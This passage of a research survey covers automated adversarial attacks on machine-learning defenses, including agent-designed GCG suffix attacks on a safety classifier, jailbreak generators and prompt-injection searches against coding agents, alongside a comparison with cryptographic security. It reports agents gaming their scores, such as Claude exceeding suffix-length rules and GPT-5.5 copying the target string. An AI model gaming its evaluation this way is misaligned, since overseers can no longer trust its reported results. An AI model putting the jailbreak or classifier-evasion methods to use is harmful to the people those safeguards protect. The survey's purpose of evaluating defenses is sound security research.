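| Attacker | Version | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March and final | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | final | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | final | 87% | 37% |

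Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Testing only on tidy code like that in the exercises would have hidden most of this difference.

These scores are old for this field, and newer ones don't seem to be public. The team's online table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% therefore shows what agents could do in mid-2025, and current ones can probably do considerably better. They shouldn't reach 100%, though, if the benchmark includes sound defenses. For example, nobody has broken, by this definition, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench.

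### Claudini

In AutoAdvExBench, the agent attacks one defense at a time. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that improve the attack algorithm itself. The algorithms are relatives of GCG, which looks for a short string of tokens, called a suffix, that makes a language model produce a chosen output. They need the model's weights, and they minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid c, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

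Here x is the suffix, c is the rest of the prompt, and t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the chosen output. If the output has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 published methods. It reads them, writes a new algorithm, runs it and studies the result, and repeats this about a hundred times. Every algorithm gets the same number of arithmetic operations, so a new one can't do better just by running longer. At the end, the researchers test the algorithms on tasks the agent never saw.

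The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The attack had to make the model skip its reasoning and call a harmful message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of these, and the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

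The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain. The researchers picked the best algorithm from each run by its score on the same 40 requests, which favors the agent. The earlier methods also seem to have run without extra tuning. But the gap is 13 requests out of 40, and the average loss on held-out requests fell from 0.91 to 0.23, so most of the improvement is probably real.

For the second test, the agent practiced on three unrelated models, forcing them to output random strings of ten tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms on MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The best ones made the 70-billion-parameter version write "Hacked" for all 50 held-out instructions. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82% of them. Making a model write one word is much easier than making an agent leak a file. The paper calls its loop an automated form of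 adaptive attack, but the agent never saw MetaSecAlign while it designed these algorithms, so this was a very strong static attack by Carlini and colleagues' definition.

### Tuning, recombining and inventing

To test whether its agent did more than tune settings, *Claudini* ran Optuna, a standard tuning program, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The agent beat Optuna's best result on its sixth attempt. On held-out random strings, the agent's best algorithm reached a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned method.

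Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, made a similar comparison for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Their coding agent had 30 rounds to improve a program that writes jailbreaks for GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, the attack succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new types of prompt, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The best single rounds under the last two conditions reached 83% and 85%, so letting the agent rewrite the whole program mainly made good results more consistent.

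Nearly all of Claudini's progress came from combining and tuning published methods. When the agents started with only GCG and internet access instead of the full library, the best loss on the training strings rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck. Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen attacks also used only known techniques, so these agents can do much of what they thought couldn't be automated, though the agents could still fail against a defense that only a new kind of attack can break.

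### Agents that read the defense or attack other agents

Coding assistants can also attack a defense by reading its source code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that assistants such as Claude Code found hidden prompts and assumptions in the code of three prompt-injection defenses, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants then wrote injections tailored to what they had found, which raised attack success rates by up to 50% to 60%. A human expert begins an adaptive attack in much the same way, and a defense's designer can try this method with little effort.

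Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, assume a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defense is running and sees only how often an injection works. A language model uses a ranked list of earlier injections to generate possible reasons why they did well or badly, then writes a new one. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defenses tested had stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The new injections got past four of those five more often, and they got past PIGuard 28.0% of the time, up from 0%. The exception was Progent, which limits the agent's actions. It had also withstood Narisetty and colleagues' handwritten attack, though neither attack was especially strong.

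*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) uses a research loop to attack Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that can change files and run commands. Before each attack, the attacking agent must write down why the attack should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations. One such explanation is that several harmless-looking edits can together remove a security check.

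With one attempt per held-out task, these explanations led to successful attacks 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. The simpler, fixed attacks published with the three benchmarks came closer, averaging 37.0% over the same settings, and on one benchmark they did slightly better than the loop. Testers should therefore keep running these older attacks alongside the automated ones.

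### An automated attack as the minimum test

*Claudini* argues that every new defense should have to survive a loop like its own, and that robustness claims are not credible otherwise. This is a good rule for rejecting weak defenses, because a working attack refutes a claim no matter who or what wrote it, and anyone can check the attack on new inputs. Designers also have less excuse for not attacking their own defenses, since AutoAdvExBench's agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

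Survival is much weaker evidence, because the loop can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense, such as old software, a short time limit or a missing method. PIGuard's 28.0% would look fairly good if Nasr and colleagues' search hadn't already got past it much more often with other models behind the filter. *APEX* tried AutoDojo with a different model, found that it hardly improved on the original attacks, and sensibly left it out of the results as too weak a test. Publishing the figures with that explanation would have been better still.

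A tester can check whether an agent's failure to break a defense is evidence of robustness by running the same agent, with the same budget, on a deliberately weakened version of the defense, such as one with adversarial examples planted using Zimmermann and colleagues' method.

The tester also has to check the successes, because agents often improve the score without improving the attack. After about 95 rounds against the safeguard model, Claude began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed, try many random seeds and start from the previous best suffix. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on held-out requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 copied the target string into the starting suffix. Testing on held-out strings didn't expose this trick because it worked on them too, with a loss of 0.04, the lowest of any agent. The problem showed up only on a different task, the attack on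 MetaSecAlign, where the algorithm did worse than the tuned earlier methods.

The score can also be wrong. Gautam and colleagues first gave their judges a published set of instructions and tested them on answers that people had already labeled. About a third of the answers the judges marked as harmful were not. A loop that optimizes such a score will produce more of these mistakes. Mao and colleagues use a separate agent to check for cheating and poor explanations every ten rounds. Without it, success fell by only 1.5 points during the search but by 17.8 points on held-out tasks.

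Criminals can use the same tools. The *Claudini* team sees limited potential for serious misuse, partly because its algorithms need the target's weights. That argument doesn't apply to attacks that work through an ordinary API. Gautam and colleagues' full run, which produced two sets of 200 jailbreak prompts, cost $116, took about 15 hours and needed no graphics processors.

Operators do have the advantage of running the loop first, with full access to their own system. Mao and colleagues wrote patches for the weaknesses their loop had found, and attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 points. A second search against the patched agents would show how much of that drop lasts once the attacker adapts. Attackers can also wait for a better agent to run the loop, so an operator has to repeat the test whenever one is released.

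## How often published defenses fail, and the comparison with cryptography

Carlini and colleagues report in AutoAdvExBench that by early 2025, later attacks had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples to be ineffective. Nobody knows what share of all defenses that is. The main re-evaluations report break rates from about 25% to 100%, depending on which defenses the testers chose and what they counted as a break.

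| Re-evaluation | How the testers chose | Tested | Broken | What "broken" means here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | The first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples | 10 | 10 | An informed attacker evades the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, two helped only on simple data |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Every paper at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 9 | 7 | Accuracy far below the claim, in one case only partly |
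| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Hand-picked from three conferences to show different ideas | 13 | 13 | Accuracy well below the claim, usually no better than without the defense |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Recent papers whose models they could get, deterministic models only | 49 | 13 | Accuracy more than 10 points below the claim |
| Bryniarski and colleagues, 2021 | Detectors that nobody had broken | 4 | 4 | The best attack succeeds at least 83% of the time |
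| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | Defenses that optimize at test time | 9 | 5 | Accuracy more than 10 points below the claim |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Picked to cover a range of methods for language models | 12 | 12 | Attack success far above the original figure, over 90% for most |

### Why the counts don't add up to a failure rate

The table lists 64 breaks in 106 tests, or 60%, but that total means very little, partly because it counts k-Winners-Take-All twice. Both Tramèr's group and Croce and Hein tested that defense.

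A bigger problem is that most of the testers chose which defenses to attack. Critics have little reason to spend months on a defense that looks sound, and researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense a contribution, so attack papers tend to focus on a flaw that many defenses share.

The 2017 and 2018 studies are less open to this objection because they chose defenses by a rule, not case by case, but they are small. If we treat the nine defenses from 2018 as a random sample of their kind, seven failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

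The failure rate depends just as much on what counts as a break. Of Croce and Hein's 49 models, 98% fail if any drop below the published figure counts, 27% if the drop has to exceed 10 points, and 16% if it has to exceed 30. Tramèr and colleagues say they weren't trying to push accuracy to zero, and that some versions of the techniques they broke may still have merit. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model counts as a survivor even though it misclassifies more than half of the attacked pictures, because its designers never claimed it would do better.

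Most defenses have never been tested a second time. Most of the code that the AutoAdvExBench team tried would not run, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, which are not evidence that the results were wrong. Thirty known breaks among the benchmark's 1,652 candidate papers would be less than 2%, but that would not show that the other 98% work.

People who design new defenses don't always know about published breaks of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guidelines that an "unfortunately large number" of defenses had fallen to existing attacks without any modification, and that many defenses were based on earlier work that others had since broken completely. They give no figures, and nobody seems to have counted how often papers cite a defense without citing its break.

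### Backdoors, privacy and unlearning

Research on backdoors does have a systematic survey. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with training, for instance by adding pictures that carry a small sticker and a wrong label, so that the model behaves normally until the sticker appears. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers, covering the backdoor defenses published at nine leading conferences from 2018 to 2025 and two popular ones from elsewhere. Hardly any of them tested an attacker who knew about the defense. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The group then re-ran 16 of the defenses and found that results varied a lot with the set-up and performance dropped substantially on harder data and against stealthier attacks.

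Privacy defenses have the same weakness. In model inversion, an attacker with a face recognizer's weights tries to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Papers that propose defenses often run one standard attack with its published settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) changed that attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. Against a defense called NegLS, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against an undefended model it rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so NegLS still helps, though far less than it had seemed.

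The results also depended on the classifier used to identify the reconstructed faces. For one adversarially trained recognizer, an ordinary classifier identified 43.0% of the faces, while an adversarially trained classifier identified 90.1% of the same pictures.

Nasr and colleagues cite similar breaks of defenses against poisoned training data and of unlearning methods, which are supposed to remove knowledge from a trained model. They also cite breaks of defenses against membership inference, where the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

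Rando and colleagues think progress is getting harder to track. In their view, the problems researchers now study with language models are less clearly defined than the old ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A general-purpose chatbot, for instance, has no single well-defined task to secure.

### What a cryptographic claim covers

Cryptographers also design systems that attackers will study, but they hold security claims to a much stricter standard. A digital signature, for example, lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. In the usual definition of security, the attacker gets the public key and valid signatures on any messages they choose, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. The scheme is secure if no attacker within a stated limit on computation has more than a tiny chance of winning. Such attackers include those whose methods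 nobody has thought of yet.

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designers to submit encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. Bernstein (2023) explains in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* that every attack on a submission had to take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher, by trying them all. NIST put this limit at 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, or about 10⁴³. A thousand processors that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete only about 10²³ in a day.

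An attack that rarely succeeds can also break a cryptographic scheme, because cryptographers divide the work an attack takes by its probability of success. One attack on the LEDAcrypt scheme took about as much work as 2⁴⁹ AES encryptions and recovered only one key in 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion). The ratio is 2⁹⁷, far below the roughly 2¹²⁸ encryptions needed to try every AES-128 key, so Bernstein counts the scheme as broken.

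Nobody can test a cryptographic scheme against every attacker, so designers rely on a hardness assumption, the assumption that a precisely stated mathematical problem takes too long to solve. They then try to prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve the problem. Bernstein is skeptical about how much such proofs help in practice. He found anecdotes on both sides but no comparison of failure rates, and the lack of such a comparison also makes adversarial defenses hard to judge.

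Designers also leave a security margin. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers measure the margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and the attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

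Cryptographers attack each other's schemes in public for years before anyone relies on them. Liu (2025) asked the readers of NIST's mailing list to attack the candidates in a later contest and look for mistakes in their security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

### Nearly half of the submissions failed

Even with all this, cryptographic schemes fail often. Bernstein counted how many of the 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 had been broken by November 2023:

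| Group | Submissions | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those that survived the first round of review | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

This is much closer to a real failure rate than anything in the table of re-evaluations. The pool was fixed in advance, and the same definition applied to every scheme. A scheme counted as broken if a known attack made its smallest proposed version easier to break than AES-128. When the difficulty of an attack was unclear, Bernstein counted the scheme as unbroken, so the true rates could be higher.

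The schemes NIST selected failed more often than the group it chose from. It kept 10 of the 12 schemes that later broke and only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that random selection would do this badly less than 1% of the time. But that assumes independent failures, and four of the 10 schemes were close relatives that were broken together. He also suggests that cryptanalysts may focus more on the schemes NIST selects. In that case, some of the rejected schemes may look safe only because people stopped attacking them, like the many adversarial defenses that nobody has re-tested.

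Two of the failures came very late. In 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for Rainbow, a signature scheme, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. That July, NIST's *Third Round Status Report* advanced SIKE, an encryption scheme, to a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest current version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

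### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's later contest for additional signature schemes. It was one of nine to reach the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). On July 28, Anthropic published an attack on it that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

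HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a type of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice until the model found such a symmetry. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

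The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the intended security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK. They withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack appeared, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), and NIST now lists it as withdrawn. Designers of adversarial defenses have rarely withdrawn them, even after attacks that reduced their accuracy to zero.

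HAWK is one of several such cases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Many ciphers have had far less scrutiny than AES, and automated attacks will presumably find more weak ones.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense is the closest thing in machine learning to a security proof. Its guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it needs no hardness assumption and holds even against an attacker with unlimited computation.

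In randomized smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, suppose that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that the winning label gets a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no l2 change smaller than R can alter the result, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary between two labels. If an attacker moves the picture a distance d straight towards the boundary, the label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half exactly when d = R. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary is worse.

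For pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 give Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.28 and R = 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers every l-infinity change up to about 1.5/255, well short of the usual 8/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training against large changes to CIFAR-10 images.

The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which caps R at 0.62. At that confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

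Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its total is above zero, and it adds 16,777,216 to a total of 0.4 and later subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the result is still 0.4, so the answer is "yes". In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216.4 rounds to 16,777,216, so the result is zero and the answer is "no". A checking program based on exact arithmetic would certify the wrong answer. Ordinary networks rarely contain such a step, but a dishonest supplier could plant one, and smaller errors can matter for pictures at the edge of the certified range. Including the worst possible rounding error in the proof fixes the problem but makes the guarantee slightly weaker.

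More often, the attacker does something that the theorem doesn't cover. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) warns that researchers have designed adaptive attacks on certified defenses too. For example, a faint tint over a whole picture may look harmless and still exceed the l2 limit. An attacker who can make larger changes can even obtain a certificate for a wrong label, because a certificate guarantees only that pictures near the submitted one get the same label. The smoothed malware detectors in EXE-Bench had the same limitation.

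### Where the comparison breaks down

A computer can check exactly whether a signature is valid, so cryptographers can state a theorem that covers everything they care about, at least for the scheme on paper. No formula defines which pictures show a cat, so researchers proving something about a classifier have to use a substitute such as the norm ball. Even a reasonable substitute is hard to find for a chatbot that must never give harmful answers.

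Cryptographers can also increase security with little extra computation. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. Nobody has found a comparable setting for classifiers. Larger models and more data do help, but they require the enormous amount of compute that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated.

Holding classifiers to the cryptographic standard would also be unfair. Cryptographers would abandon a signature scheme if an attack broke one key in a thousand with little effort, whereas the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Such a classifier can still be worth using if the attacker gains little from each error or if the system has other safeguards.

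Some of the difference is only custom, though. Cryptographers treated Beullens's attack on Rainbow and Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE as major results, even though each applied to a single scheme. Machine-learning researchers could also reward such work, and their attacks are usually easier to check. Anyone can run a classifier on the altered pictures, whereas two of Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

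Cryptographers can also keep a doubtful scheme out of use, as they did with HAWK, because older ones still work. But companies that sell image-reading AI have no robust alternative. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public models and sent the pictures it produced to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time in hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or accept forbidden images.
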